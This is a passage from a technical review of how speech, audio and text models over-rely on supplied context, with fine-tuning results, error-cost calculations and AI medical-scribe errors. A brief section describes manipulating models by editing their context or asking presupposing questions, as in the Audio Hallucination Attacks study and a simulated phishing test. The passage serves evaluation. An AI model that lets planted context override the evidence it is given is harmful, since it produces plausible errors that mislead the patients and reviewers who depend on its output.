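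To find the cause, the team replaced the profile with other text of about the same length. The table gives WER for two untrained models. The study caps each utterance's error rate at 100% and averages over utterances, so its figures aren't comparable with those for the TED talks.

| Text given with the recording | Voxtral-Small | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| Correct profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
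| Profile of a speaker with a different condition | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| Unrelated text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| Extra transcription instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

Most of the damage came from having unfamiliar text in the prompt, regardless of its content. Moure and colleagues rule out length as a cause because the extra instructions did little harm. This is true for Gemma, but in Voxtral the instructions account for 1.4 of the 5.0 points.

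The team then used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of Voxtral-Small, one on recordings without profiles and the other on mixed prompts. In the mixed prompts, each utterance came with no profile or with one of two kinds of profile, chosen at random each time, which amounts to context dropout at a rate of one third. The team divided 437 speakers into five groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other four, so all 11,218 test utterances came from speakers the model had not been fine-tuned on.

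| Training | Test prompt | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | No profile | 13.9% |
| None | Correct profile | 18.9% |
| Recordings only | No profile | 6.65% |
| Mixed prompts | No profile | 6.73% |
| Mixed prompts | Correct profile | 6.59% |

Training on recordings alone reduced WER by 52%, the same reduction that the abstract attributes to the mixed prompts. Recordings-only training accounts for about 99% of the improvement from mixed training, and the remaining difference of less than 0.1 points is well within chance (p = 0.55). Mixed training eliminated the extra errors that the profile caused in the untrained model, with little or no loss of accuracy when no profile was present. Gemma-4-E2B also reached the same WER, 20.4%, after either kind of training.

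After mixed training, Voxtral did equally well with correct and wrong profiles, to within half a point. Gemma did slightly better with correct ones, by 0.46 points at most. The models had learned to tolerate this kind of text but hardly to use it. Even an ideal learner would gain little here, because a rating of 4 out of 7 for imprecise consonants is very little help in working out which word someone spoke. A wrong profile doesn't point to any particular wrong word either, so the result doesn't show that these models would transcribe speech correctly when given a note with the wrong dose.

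Moure and colleagues argue that the profile does help on hard utterances. On utterances where the version trained on recordings alone had a WER above 40%, the mixed version with the profile had a WER 11.7 points lower for Voxtral and 9.2 points lower for Gemma. Much of this difference could be a selection effect. These utterances were selected because one model did badly on them, partly by chance, so a different model of equal quality would tend to do better on them without any profile.

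The clinicians' severity ratings measure difficulty without this problem, and grouping speakers by them shows no such pattern. WER fell from 3.1% to 3.0% for speakers with mild impairment and stayed at 13.1% for those with moderate impairment. Only 21 utterances came from severely impaired speakers, too few to judge.

The same doubt applies to the study's proposal to supply the profile only for hard utterances. Doing so lowered WER by about 10%, but choosing the utterances required the correct transcripts. The practical signals the team tried, such as disagreement between the two models, did not reproduce the gain.

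### Earlier turns of a conversation

Earlier turns in a conversation can contain the name a model has to recognise. In *Abstract Compression of Conversational Audio Context for LLM-based ASR*, Kumar, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal on scripted calls and also tested it on 1,465 utterances from real ones. In one scripted call about cars, a recogniser without context transcribed "Buick Encore" as "viewer concourse". With the earlier turns, which also contain the car's name, it got the name right.

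On the real calls, a version trained on single utterances had a word error rate (WER) of 13.4%, which rose to 14.5% when it also received the recordings and transcripts of ten earlier turns. A version trained with up to ten earlier turns reached 12.7% with the same history. The gain was larger on names and similar terms. On these, the single-utterance version had an error rate of 25.6% without history and 27.2% with it, while the version trained with history had 23.3%. The transcripts of earlier turns were correct in both training and testing, so these results are a best case and don't measure the effect of errors in the history.

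Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*, found a similar reversal in meetings where people talk over one another. They gave Qwen3-Omni an earlier recording of the speaker it had to transcribe. Before training, adding the recording raised the share of wrong characters from 29.7% to 33.3%. After training, the share was 24.6% with the recording, compared with 30.3% for a version trained and tested without it.

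In their main experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately included unhelpful history in the training data. They generated Mandarin conversations for roughly 175,000 names and terms. For each one, they wrote five different histories, each with a user's question and an assistant's reply, and kept the next question the same. In some histories, they miswrote the name by changing one character, preferably to one with the same pronunciation. The resulting 873,000 training examples pair synthetic speech with matching text.

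The table shows the share of 250 new names that the models transcribed correctly before and after training.

| History | Qwen3-Omni, text history | Qwen3-Omni, text and speech history | Step-Audio-2-mini, text history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% → 76.8% | 74.0% → 76.8% | 67.2% → 72.8% |
| Unrelated topic | 68.4% → 76.4% | 69.6% → 75.6% | 63.2% → 70.8% |
| Related topic without the name | 74.0% → 83.2% | 77.6% → 83.6% | 63.2% → 76.0% |
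| Correct name | 95.6% → 97.2% | 97.6% → 98.8% | 93.2% → 96.0% |
| Wrong name in the user's transcript, correct name in the reply | 96.0% → 98.4% | 97.6% → 98.8% | 90.0% → 97.6% |
| Wrong name in both | 67.6% → 77.2% | 71.6% → 82.4% | 52.8% → 77.4% |

Before training, an unrelated text history lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy by 5.6 points, or 14 of the 250 names. After training, the drop was one name. A history that contained only the wrong name lowered accuracy by 6.4 points before training and had no effect afterwards. When the history also included the user's earlier speech, in which the name is pronounced correctly, the trained model did 5.6 points better than without any history. In this test, the model became more resistant to unhelpful history without losing the gains from helpful history.

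The ideal learner can't fully explain this result. The training data contain about as many histories with only the wrong name as with only the correct one. If the model couldn't tell these histories apart, e would be about one half, and the model should have ignored which form of the name the history contained. Instead, Qwen3-Omni transcribed 97.2% of the names correctly after a text history with the correct name and 77.2% after one with the wrong name.

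The model probably recognises many of the wrong names as odd, because changing a character in a real name often produces one that nobody uses. It may therefore have learned to rely less on malformed names. This would help little with "John" and "Joan", which are both ordinary names.

The test conversations also came from the same process as the training conversations, so the tests covered only the kinds of error the models had trained on. Li and colleagues trained a separate LoRA correction for each type of input, including one for recordings without history, so the results don't show whether a model trained with history still works well without it.

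They also don't show how much of the resistance came from the unhelpful histories, since practice with this prompt format might have produced some of it, as it did with the clinical profiles. A version trained only on the histories with correct names would provide a comparison.

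## Does the effect carry over to other datasets and architectures?

The effect is clearest in text-only language models. Two research groups found that training with helpful documents improves a model's answers when it has documents but worsens them when it has none. The results for images and sound are more mixed. A vision-language model may describe images more accurately if its language model was trained with documents. In one audio model, the same training data raised or lowered reliance on text depending on which part of the model was trained on it.

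### Documents against memory

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents. None, four or all eight were from the question's own field, and the rest were from the other three fields, so only their relevance varied. The team then tested the models on new questions with documents that supported the correct answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents.

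Models trained on more relevant documents did better with supporting documents and worse in the other two conditions. These declines were significant across model sizes and fields.

This comparison may overstate the harm that helpful context does. The models that saw only documents from other fields practiced ignoring documents, which should help them resist misleading ones. Models fine-tuned on the questions alone would be a more neutral baseline. The team also trained such models, but used them to study what changes inside a model.

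Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which carries information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training with relevant documents shifted the updates towards attention, and the shift was significant in 19 of 20 combinations of model size and field. To test whether this shift causes the dependence on context, the team updated only one of the two parts in three smaller models. Training only the feed-forward networks gave better results without documents and smaller losses with misleading ones, while training only attention gave better results with supporting documents but larger losses with misleading ones.

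Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that context can take the place of stored knowledge. Let I<sub>k</sub>(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold to keep its average error at or below ρ when the model sees k tokens of context. For any longer context m:

I<sub>m</sub>(ρ) ≤ I<sub>k</sub>(ρ)

The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do whatever the other model does, so it never needs to store more. This shows that dependence on context is possible, but not that the model must store less. Only experiments can show whether training produces this dependence.

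Training doesn't always produce the effect. The team trained very small models from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. For simple operations on bits or strings, the models depended more on the examples as their number grew. Dependence didn't grow for arithmetic modulo 10, and for a cipher that shifts letters it changed only with the longest prompts. The average training update shrank only in the tasks where dependence grew. Models may therefore come to rely on context mainly when using it is easier than learning the rule. Copying a name from a note is presumably also easier than recognising the name from its sound.

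The team's experiment on context length is weaker evidence. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on books, varying the context length but not the total amount of text. Scores on ordinary test questions peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then fell. But a model trained only on long passages may do badly on short questions for reasons unrelated to memory, and the team found signs that the best length depends partly on the length of the test items.

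The parallel with speech recognition is only partial. In both cases, context that predicts the answer leaves the model less to learn by other means. But without the documents, the text model in these experiments has only its memory, whereas a speech recogniser without notes in its prompt still has the recording. Its accuracy then depends on how well it has learned to turn sound into words. The results on attention carry over even less directly, because a model uses attention to draw on both the recording and the notes, so a shift towards attention could strengthen the use of either.

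### A context-trained language model behind an image encoder

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three language models to follow instructions. One version learned from examples that included relevant documents, drawn from a set of 29,000, and the other from examples without documents. On test questions that came with documents, the versions trained with documents scored 5.5 points higher on average over 11 datasets, but they scored lower on questions without documents.

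Some of the largest gains were on questions whose documents contradict what a model learned in training. The context-trained version of Llama 2 gave the document's answer 75.1% of the time, and the other version 54.1%. The benchmark counts that answer as correct, so its score measures faithfulness in the text-only sense.

Models trained on false facts with documents in context also memorised those facts less strongly, and forgot less of what they had known before, than models trained without documents. This fits the earlier prediction that a model learns little from an example whose context already provides the answer.

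The effect also depends on which words the model learns to predict. The team computed the loss only on the answers. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, a variant that also learned to predict the words of the training documents relied less on documents at test time, apparently because it had absorbed more of the training documents' content.

To test the effect on vision, Lee and colleagues attached an image encoder to each language model and trained all the combinations the same way on the same image data. The table shows scores first without context training, then with it.

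| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, questions about objects (higher is better) | 84.7 → 85.5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 87.9 → 88.8 |
| AMBER, invented objects (lower is better) | 9.3 → 7.3 | 9.1 → 8.6 | 8.5 → 7.2 |
| AMBER, "Hal" score | 38.8 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 47.2 | 34.4 → 40.2 |
| ImageInWords, detailed captions (higher is better) | 54.1 → 55.9 | 54.5 → 56.8 | 56.7 → 58.7 |
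| LLaVA-Wild, rated by GPT-4 (higher is better) | 53.4 → 70.9 | 55.7 → 74.2 | 60.1 → 78.5 |

The gains are small except on LLaVA-Wild, where the average gain was 18.1 points. The team had changed the rating instructions there to penalise invented details more heavily. Under the original instructions, the average gain was 8.8 points.

The paper marks higher "Hal" scores as better, but this appears to be a mistake. The score seems to measure the share of descriptions that contain any invented object, which should be low. If so, Llama 2 improved on this score and the other two models got worse. A model can invent a smaller share of the objects it names and still invent at least one object in more of its descriptions, for example if it names more objects.

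Even with these reservations, the result casts some doubt on the idea that training on helpful context weakens perception. Images, like documents, are external input to the language model. Training with documents may therefore teach a model to rely on either kind of input over its own priors.

The context-trained models might still be misled by a false caption. The image tests measure whether a model invents things that aren't in the image, so they test its reliance on the image against its own expectations, not against misleading text. Context training could make a model rely more on both the image and the accompanying text. Barua and colleagues' method would measure reliance on each in the two versions, but nobody has applied it to these models.

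Lee and colleagues also trained single models on mixtures of examples with and without documents. A roughly equal mixture gave the best balance, but two separate models worked better, with the context-trained one answering whenever the prompt contained a document. This rule does not protect against misleading context, because it sends a question with a wrong document to the model that relies on documents most.

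### Training the projector or the language model

Billa used Ultravox to test whether the projector or the language model determines which source a model follows when speech and text conflict. He fine-tuned only the projector in one version and added a LoRA correction to the language model's attention modules in another. Half of the training examples had a correct transcript, and the rest had a transcript with a changed number or adjective, for which the right answer matched the recording. The test used 29,263 items with other kinds of change, such as an added "not" or a different time of day.

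| Version | Followed a false transcript | Correct with audio alone | Correct with a true transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Projector trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained with LoRA | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Training the projector raised text dominance by 26.5 percentage points (54% of the starting rate), and training the language model lowered it by 23.9 points (48%). The paper sometimes writes the percentage-point changes with a percent sign.

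Billa concludes that the choice between sources depends more on the language model than on the audio path. The third column of the table makes this less certain, because after training, both versions did barely better with audio alone than the 50% expected from guessing. Damaged perception is enough to explain why the projector-trained version followed the text. Billa similarly suggests that the retrained projector produces vectors unlike those the frozen language model was trained on.

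The LoRA version is harder to explain. By the estimate used earlier for ALME, a model with 56.3% accuracy identifies the answer from the recording in only about 13% of cases and guesses in the rest. Yet the LoRA version chose the recording's answer in about three quarters of the conflicts.

The model may have learned to choose the option that isn't in the transcript, which Gemini may also have done when told that the transcript was corrupted. In the tests, the prompt warns about errors only when the transcript is false. If the training prompts followed the same pattern, the model could have learned from the warning alone when to reject the transcript's answer. This shortcut would also explain why accuracy with true transcripts stayed high.

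The results by language, however, are evidence against the shortcut explanation. Text dominance fell from 37.4% to 7.6% in English but only from 56.9% to 49.8% in Chinese, and it changed just as little in Arabic and Japanese. The shortcut requires only reading, so it should have worked in those languages too, unless the model reads them much worse than English.

The low audio-only scores may also be partly due to the prompt format. Every training example contained a transcript, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar. Adding some examples without transcripts might have preserved more of the ability to work from audio alone, as the theory of context dropout predicts.

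### Training on questions that need the sound

Developers can also train a model on questions that the text alone doesn't answer, instead of giving it misleading text. In *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on 19,480 multiple-choice questions from the DCASE 2026 challenge, a competition in answering questions about audio. The organisers had selected the questions to favour ones that require listening.

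The team tested the models on four other benchmarks with the right recording, with silence and with a recording from another question. Their measure of sensitivity to audio is the accuracy with the right recording minus the average accuracy in the other two conditions:

S = A<sub>original</sub> − (A<sub>silent</sub> + A<sub>mismatched</sub>) / 2

The paper reports how much accuracy and S changed with training. The table shows the change in accuracy without the right recording, in percentage points, which we calculated by subtracting the change in S from the change in accuracy.

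| Benchmark | Qwen2-Audio, before → after | Change without the right recording | Qwen2.5-Omni, before → after | Change without the right recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADQA-Bench | 36.9% → 51.1% | +5.0 | 41.9% → 54.4% | +8.0 |
| MMAR | 41.2% → 52.5% | +4.4 | 53.7% → 65.7% | +5.2 |
| MMSU | 47.3% → 58.8% | +4.7 | 54.1% → 64.9% | +4.9 |
| MMAU | 59.7% → 58.6% | +8.0 | 77.0% → 63.5% | −6.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, both models became more accurate and more sensitive to the audio. But between a third and two thirds of each accuracy gain also appeared without the right recording, so that part can't come from better use of the audio. The models may instead have learned the answer format or patterns typical of such questions.

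On MMAU, both models became less sensitive to audio, and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy dropped by 13.5 points. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy without the right recording rose by 8 points. This rise doesn't fit the idea that the training discouraged the models from using clues in the text, which help on MMAU.

Cho and colleagues then blocked connections inside the models to see what training had changed. Sound influenced the models' internal representations of the answer options in the early and middle layers, both before and after training. Training changed a later step. Blocking the final answer's access to the options made little difference before training, but afterwards it clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. Training therefore seems mainly to have taught the models to use information they already had, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' results on tone and stress.

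The two models differed in which layers needed training. Qwen2-Audio reached an average accuracy of 54.8% when only layers 8 to 15 were trained, almost the same as the 55.3% it reached when all layers were trained. Qwen2.5-Omni reached at most 54.5% when a single block of layers was trained, compared with 62.1% for all layers. Training only part of a model may therefore work for one architecture and fail for another.

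Many of the training questions did not require the sound. In *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, Nam (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, the challenge's 19,480 training questions without any recordings. It answered 58.7% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This may be one reason Cho and colleagues' models also improved without the right recording.

For his own system, Nam kept only the 4,738 questions that Qwen3-Omni got right with the correct recording but wrong both without a recording and with a random one. He added 237 questions without a recording, for which the model had to reply that the audio doesn't determine the answer. Fine-tuning on the combined set corrected 130 errors on the challenge's 1,607-question development set and introduced 108 new ones, raising accuracy from 65.90% to 67.27%.

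That gain could easily be chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a difference this large in either direction would occur about one time in six. Nam also picked this version from many by its score on the same questions. Two repeat training runs with other random seeds scored below the untrained model.

Most of the gain also depends on a repair step, in which a second model matches unreadable replies to the answer options. Before this step, the fine-tuned model scored 66.02%, only 0.12 points above the original. The paper reports no repaired score for the original model, so the comparison may favour the fine-tuned one.

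Nam reports that the system improved on hard questions and got worse on questions whose text gives away the answer. This pattern follows largely from how he sorted the questions. The hard group contains only questions that the original model got wrong, so the system could not score lower than that model there. It could not score higher on the other group, which contains only questions that the original model got right.

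### The studies side by side

The table adds three earlier studies of speech and sound, by Kumar and colleagues; Li, Tang and colleagues; and Wang, Deng and colleagues. Numbers are changes in percentage points, and positive numbers always mean better performance. Cells with words give only the direction of an effect, and blank cells mean the study did not measure that effect. The first four rows compare models trained with context to models trained with irrelevant or no context. The other rows compare the same model before and after training.

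| Study | Input | Model | Training data | Helpful context | No context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Text | Qwen3, five sizes | Questions with relevant documents | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Lee and colleagues | Text | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Instructions with relevant documents | +3.8 to +6.3 | Worse | |
| Lee and colleagues | Images | The same three with an image encoder | As above, then image data | | +0.4 to +0.9 (POPE) | |
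| Kumar and colleagues | Speech | Phi-4-Multimodal | Calls with correct earlier turns | +1.8 | | |
| Billa | Speech | Ultravox, projector | Half true, half false transcripts | −0.8 | −26.3 | −26.5 |
| Billa | Speech | Ultravox, LoRA | Half true, half false transcripts | +0.9 | −23.8 | +23.9 |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Speech | Qwen3-Omni | Histories with correct, wrong or no name | +1.6 | | +9.6 |
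| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Everyday sounds | Qwen2-Audio | Mismatched text only | −9.1 | | +40.6 |
| Cho and colleagues | Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Questions chosen to need the sound | | −1.1 to +14.3 | |
| Cho and colleagues | Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Questions chosen to need the sound | | −13.5 to +12.5 | |
| Nam | Audio | Qwen3-Omni | A quarter of the same questions, plus 237 without audio | | +1.4 | |

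Only the first row, which concerns text, shows the complete pattern for training on helpful context. Of the audio models here, only Kumar and colleagues' was trained purely on helpful context, and they did not test it with missing or misleading history. Guo and colleagues tested recognisers trained on correct history by giving them irrelevant history, but the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

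Comparisons between rows usually mix differences in architecture with differences in data. Qwen3-Omni gained far less from the challenge questions than the two older models did, but Nam used a quarter of the questions, a smaller LoRA correction, a frozen audio encoder and a different test set. Qwen3-Omni also started from a much higher score. The text and speech rows differ in almost everything, including the task.

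Comparisons within a single study are cleaner, but they don't isolate architecture either. Cho and colleagues trained both models on the same data, but the models had different pretraining data. Lee and colleagues used three language models of similar size and design, so their similar results mostly show that the effect doesn't depend on one company's pretraining data. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared different sizes of model within one family. Billa's experiment comes closest to isolating architecture, because it kept the starting model and training data the same and varied only which part of the model was trained.

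## Why does over-reliance on context matter for reliability?

Over-reliance on context changes which errors a model makes as well as how many. An error copied from context usually looks plausible, because it is a sensible word that also appears in the notes, the contact list or the patient's record. This makes it harder to notice than an ordinary recognition error, which often looks wrong on the page.

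### Errors that agree with the record

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic's experience with an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The scribe replaced the drug name pantoprazole with the Dutch word for "plant care" in one draft, and replaced the drug name nebivolol with a statement that the patient reported no fun in another. A doctor who reads either note will see that something is wrong.

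A copied error gives no such warning. If a patient's record lists a dose of "fifty" but the doctor says "fifteen", a model that follows the record writes a normal dose in a normal sentence, and checking the transcript against the record shows a match. Only someone who replays the recording or remembers the conversation can find the mistake. As the MCR-Bench results showed, the model's confidence may not reveal it either.

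How often reviewers miss such errors is uncertain. In *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) expect plausible invented details to be easy to overlook, but they didn't measure what clinicians catch before signing a note.

### How often the context has to be right

An invented example shows when reliance on context pays off. One model, the context model, gets 95% of names right with correct context and 20% with wrong context. Another, the sound-only model, ignores context and gets 80% right. If the context is correct in a share p of cases, the context model is better on average when:

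95p + 20(1 − p) > 80

This holds when p is more than 80%. In general, the break-even value of p is (N − W) / (R − W), where R is the first model's accuracy with right context, W is its accuracy with wrong context, and N is the accuracy of the model without context.

That calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Now suppose that every error the context model makes with wrong context is a copy, and that a copied error costs c times as much as an ordinary one. The two models then have equal expected costs when:

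5p + 80c(1 − p) = 20

| Cost of a copied error, compared with an ordinary one | Context must be right more than |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 57% |
| The same | 80% |
| Twice as much | 90% |
| Five times as much | 96% |
| Ten times as much | 98% |

Copied errors can do more harm overall, even when each is no more harmful than an ordinary error, because fewer of them get corrected. Suppose the context is right for 900 of 1,000 names. The context model makes 125 errors, 80 of them copied from the context, and the sound-only model makes 200. If a reviewer catches 80% of ordinary errors but only 20% of copied ones, the final transcript contains 73 errors with the context model and 40 with the sound-only model, even though the context model made fewer errors initially. With this reviewer, the context would have to be right more than 95% of the time for the context model to leave fewer errors.

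The average also doesn't show which cases go wrong. A medication list is usually right because most prescriptions stay the same from one visit to the next, but it is wrong for a dose that the doctor has just changed. Suppose doctors mention 1,000 doses, of which 900 match the record and 100 are new. The context model gets 875 right and the sound-only model gets 800. But if the transcript is used to update the record, the new doses matter most, and the context model gets only 20 of those right, while the sound-only model gets 80.

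### Losing the independent check

A pharmacist who compares a transcript with a prescription learns little from a match if the model took the dose from the prescription. We can calculate how little with the same invented numbers if we assume that each dose has only two plausible values. Then a model that gets a dose wrong when the record is wrong always repeats the record's mistake.

| Result for 1,000 doses, 900 of them right in the record | Context model | Sound-only model |
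|---|---|---|
| Transcript matches the record | 935 | 740 |
| Share of matches in which the record is right | 91.4% | 97.3% |
| Transcript differs from the record | 65 | 260 |
| Wrong records that the comparison reveals | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Without any transcript, the pharmacist could already be 90% sure of a dose. A match with the context model's transcript raises that to only 91.4%.

The sound-only transcript takes more work to use, since 180 of its 260 mismatches are false alarms. In this example, a mismatch from either model means there is about a 31% chance that the record is wrong. But the context model produces far fewer mismatches, so it misses three quarters of the wrong records that the sound-only model catches.

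### How an error persists

Once a transcript or summary becomes part of the record, a later model may use it as context. The speech recognisers that Guo and colleagues tested sometimes produced runaway repetition when given their own earlier output as history. In medical records, the effect can be much harder to notice.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) studied this with text-only language models and records from 300 hospital admissions. The researchers had one model rephrase a passage in a record, then made a second version that added a tentatively worded diagnosis the record didn't support. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version.

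The main model tested, Gemma-4-26B, included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs with the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. This difference wasn't statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores for the summaries didn't detectably change.

The models nearly always kept the wording tentative, but a tentative diagnosis can still affect care. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

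These results show that errors persist, but they don't clearly show over-reliance. The summarising models had only the record, and it can be reasonable to repeat a possibility written there. A recording of the original consultation could have shown that nobody raised the diagnosis, but a text-only model can't process audio.

Liu and colleagues tested only one round of summarising. If the main model kept 24.6% of the added diagnoses in each round, and each summary replaced the text before it, only about 6% would remain after two rounds. In practice the original entry stays in the record, and the summary adds a second mention that the next reader may take for independent support.

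### Falling quality in conversations

When a spoken conversation gets worse over several turns, the model may be over-relying on context by repeating its earlier mistakes, or it may have a different problem, which is failing to use correct information from earlier turns.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take in and produce speech, found that quality dipped after the first turn, though models often recovered in later turns by giving longer answers. It attributes the dip to difficulty incorporating earlier context, which is a problem of using context poorly rather than relying on it too much.

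*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and performance, but it gave every model a history with no mistakes in the assistant's earlier replies. Those replies could even have helped by showing the model how to follow instructions given at the start. A model that imitates good replies may also imitate bad ones, and the stable scores don't rule this out.

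An experimenter could separate the two causes by continuing each conversation twice, once with the model's own earlier replies and once with corrected versions. If the corrections improved the next answer, errors in the history were part of the problem. If the next answer still left out relevant information in the corrected history, the model was using context poorly.

### Who controls the context

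If a model relies heavily on context, anyone who can edit that context can influence the model's account of a recording. That could be a colleague who maintains a shared list of names, or an outsider whose document turns up in a search. They need no access to the recording, so verifying that it is unaltered does not protect against this. The phishing test by Deng and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on vision-language models.

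A question can also mislead a model. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested six models with about 6,500 questions on sounds absent from the recordings. Some questions asked directly whether a sound was present, and others assumed it was. For example, given a recording of ocean waves, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that no seagulls were audible, but it described seagulls when asked how far away they were.

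The table gives the share of answers that treated the absent sound as present. Plausible sounds are ones a listener might expect in the scene, and unlikely sounds have little to do with the scene.

| Model | Unlikely sound, direct question | Unlikely sound, taken for granted | Plausible sound, direct question | Plausible sound, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
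| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 68.7% | 28.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 76.3% | 21.4% | 86.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 87.1% | 15.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.4% | 84.4% | 64.3% | 90.7% |

The wording of the question made a large difference for five of the six models. Audio Flamingo 3 almost never claimed to hear an unlikely sound when asked directly, but it usually accepted the same kind of sound when the question assumed the sound was there. Its low rate on direct questions doesn't prove that it listened carefully, because a model that always answers "no" would score 0%. These results include no questions about sounds that were present, which would expose such a model.

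In a second set of tests, the false cue was in the recording itself. When the question was also worded as if a plausible sound were present, failure rates ranged from 79.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 99.2% for Audio Flamingo 3. The paper's abstract gives 95.35% for Audio Flamingo 3, which matches none of the detailed results for that model. A language model judged all the answers, and it agreed with people on 92.4% of a sample of 200 answers.

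Seth and colleagues also report a case that they interpret as an error spreading through a conversation. After a false cue about a car horn, Gemini 3 Pro described a horn-like sound in a recording of music. When it was then asked when the car horn could be heard, it answered from 0:08 to 0:12. But the second question presupposed that there was a horn, and questions of that kind often mislead Gemini without any earlier mistake. Asking the second question in a new conversation would show how much the conversation history contributed.

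When a question took an unlikely, absent sound for granted, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the sound 68.7% of the time. Instructing the model to reason step by step raised this rate to 82.9%. DPO training lowered the rate to 39.0%, but raised the failure rate for direct questions about plausible sounds from 28.3% to 33.2%. Seth and colleagues state that the training didn't make the model too ready to deny sounds, but their reported failure rates can't confirm this because they cover only absent sounds.

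### Documented errors in medical notes

The best-documented errors in real-world use come from medicine, but the evidence doesn't show how many were caused by over-reliance on context. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback from doctors in a large US hospital system, who left 467 written comments across 50,123 consultations. Of the 390 comments the team judged relevant to safety, 18.5% concerned medication errors such as wrong names and doses.

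These numbers don't give an error rate. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comment, and one of them wrote 151. Doctors can also correct a note without reporting the mistake. The comments describe what was wrong with a note but not what else the scribe had received, so we can't tell from them whether the scribe copied an error from a record or misheard a word.

The patient body Healthwatch England found that AI scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

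Ontario's procurement agency gave suppliers two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes their AI systems produced. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody mentioned, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests. The responsible minister replied that these errors arose in testing rather than in use with patients. According to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*, the auditor general noted that about 5,000 doctors in the province use such systems.

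The audit by Fox and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of errors that don't come from a supplied record, because none of the three products received one. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, producing 565 notes. They then used two AI models from different companies to try to refute each suspected error, and a third to settle disagreements. This check confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

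In many of these errors, the product added information it could not have known. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible and the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Because the patient had chest pain, the false entry could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin when it was needed. Two products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In such cases, the models probably supplied what medical notes usually contain.

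One type of error resembles over-reliance on history, though the misleading words were in the consultation itself. A clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Notes from two of the products recorded that the splint had been applied. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, lists this kind of error, in which a note keeps a statement that was later corrected, among those that clinicians should check for.

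The 31.3% is an unstable estimate of how often scribes fail. When Fox and colleagues varied how strictly the reviewing models judged errors, the share of notes in a sample with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. One of the three products also received transcripts instead of audio, so some of its errors can't have come from mishearing.

No published field study seems to have measured how often supplied context causes errors in medical, legal or meeting transcription. Fox and colleagues point out that their audit doesn't show what a scribe does when the record and the audio disagree. A study could show this by running the same consultations through the scribe with a correct record, with a record containing one wrong entry, and with no record. If an error repeated the wrong entry and appeared only when that entry was in the record, it would very probably have come from the context.

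### When ignoring context causes errors

In the same audit, access to the patient's record and the date of the visit might have kept scribes from inventing identities and dates. When Fox and colleagues excluded these errors, the share of notes with a confirmed error fell to 24.8%, which means they were the only confirmed errors in about 37 of the 177 faulty notes. A current medication list might also have helped in a case where a scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into the antihistamine cetirizine.

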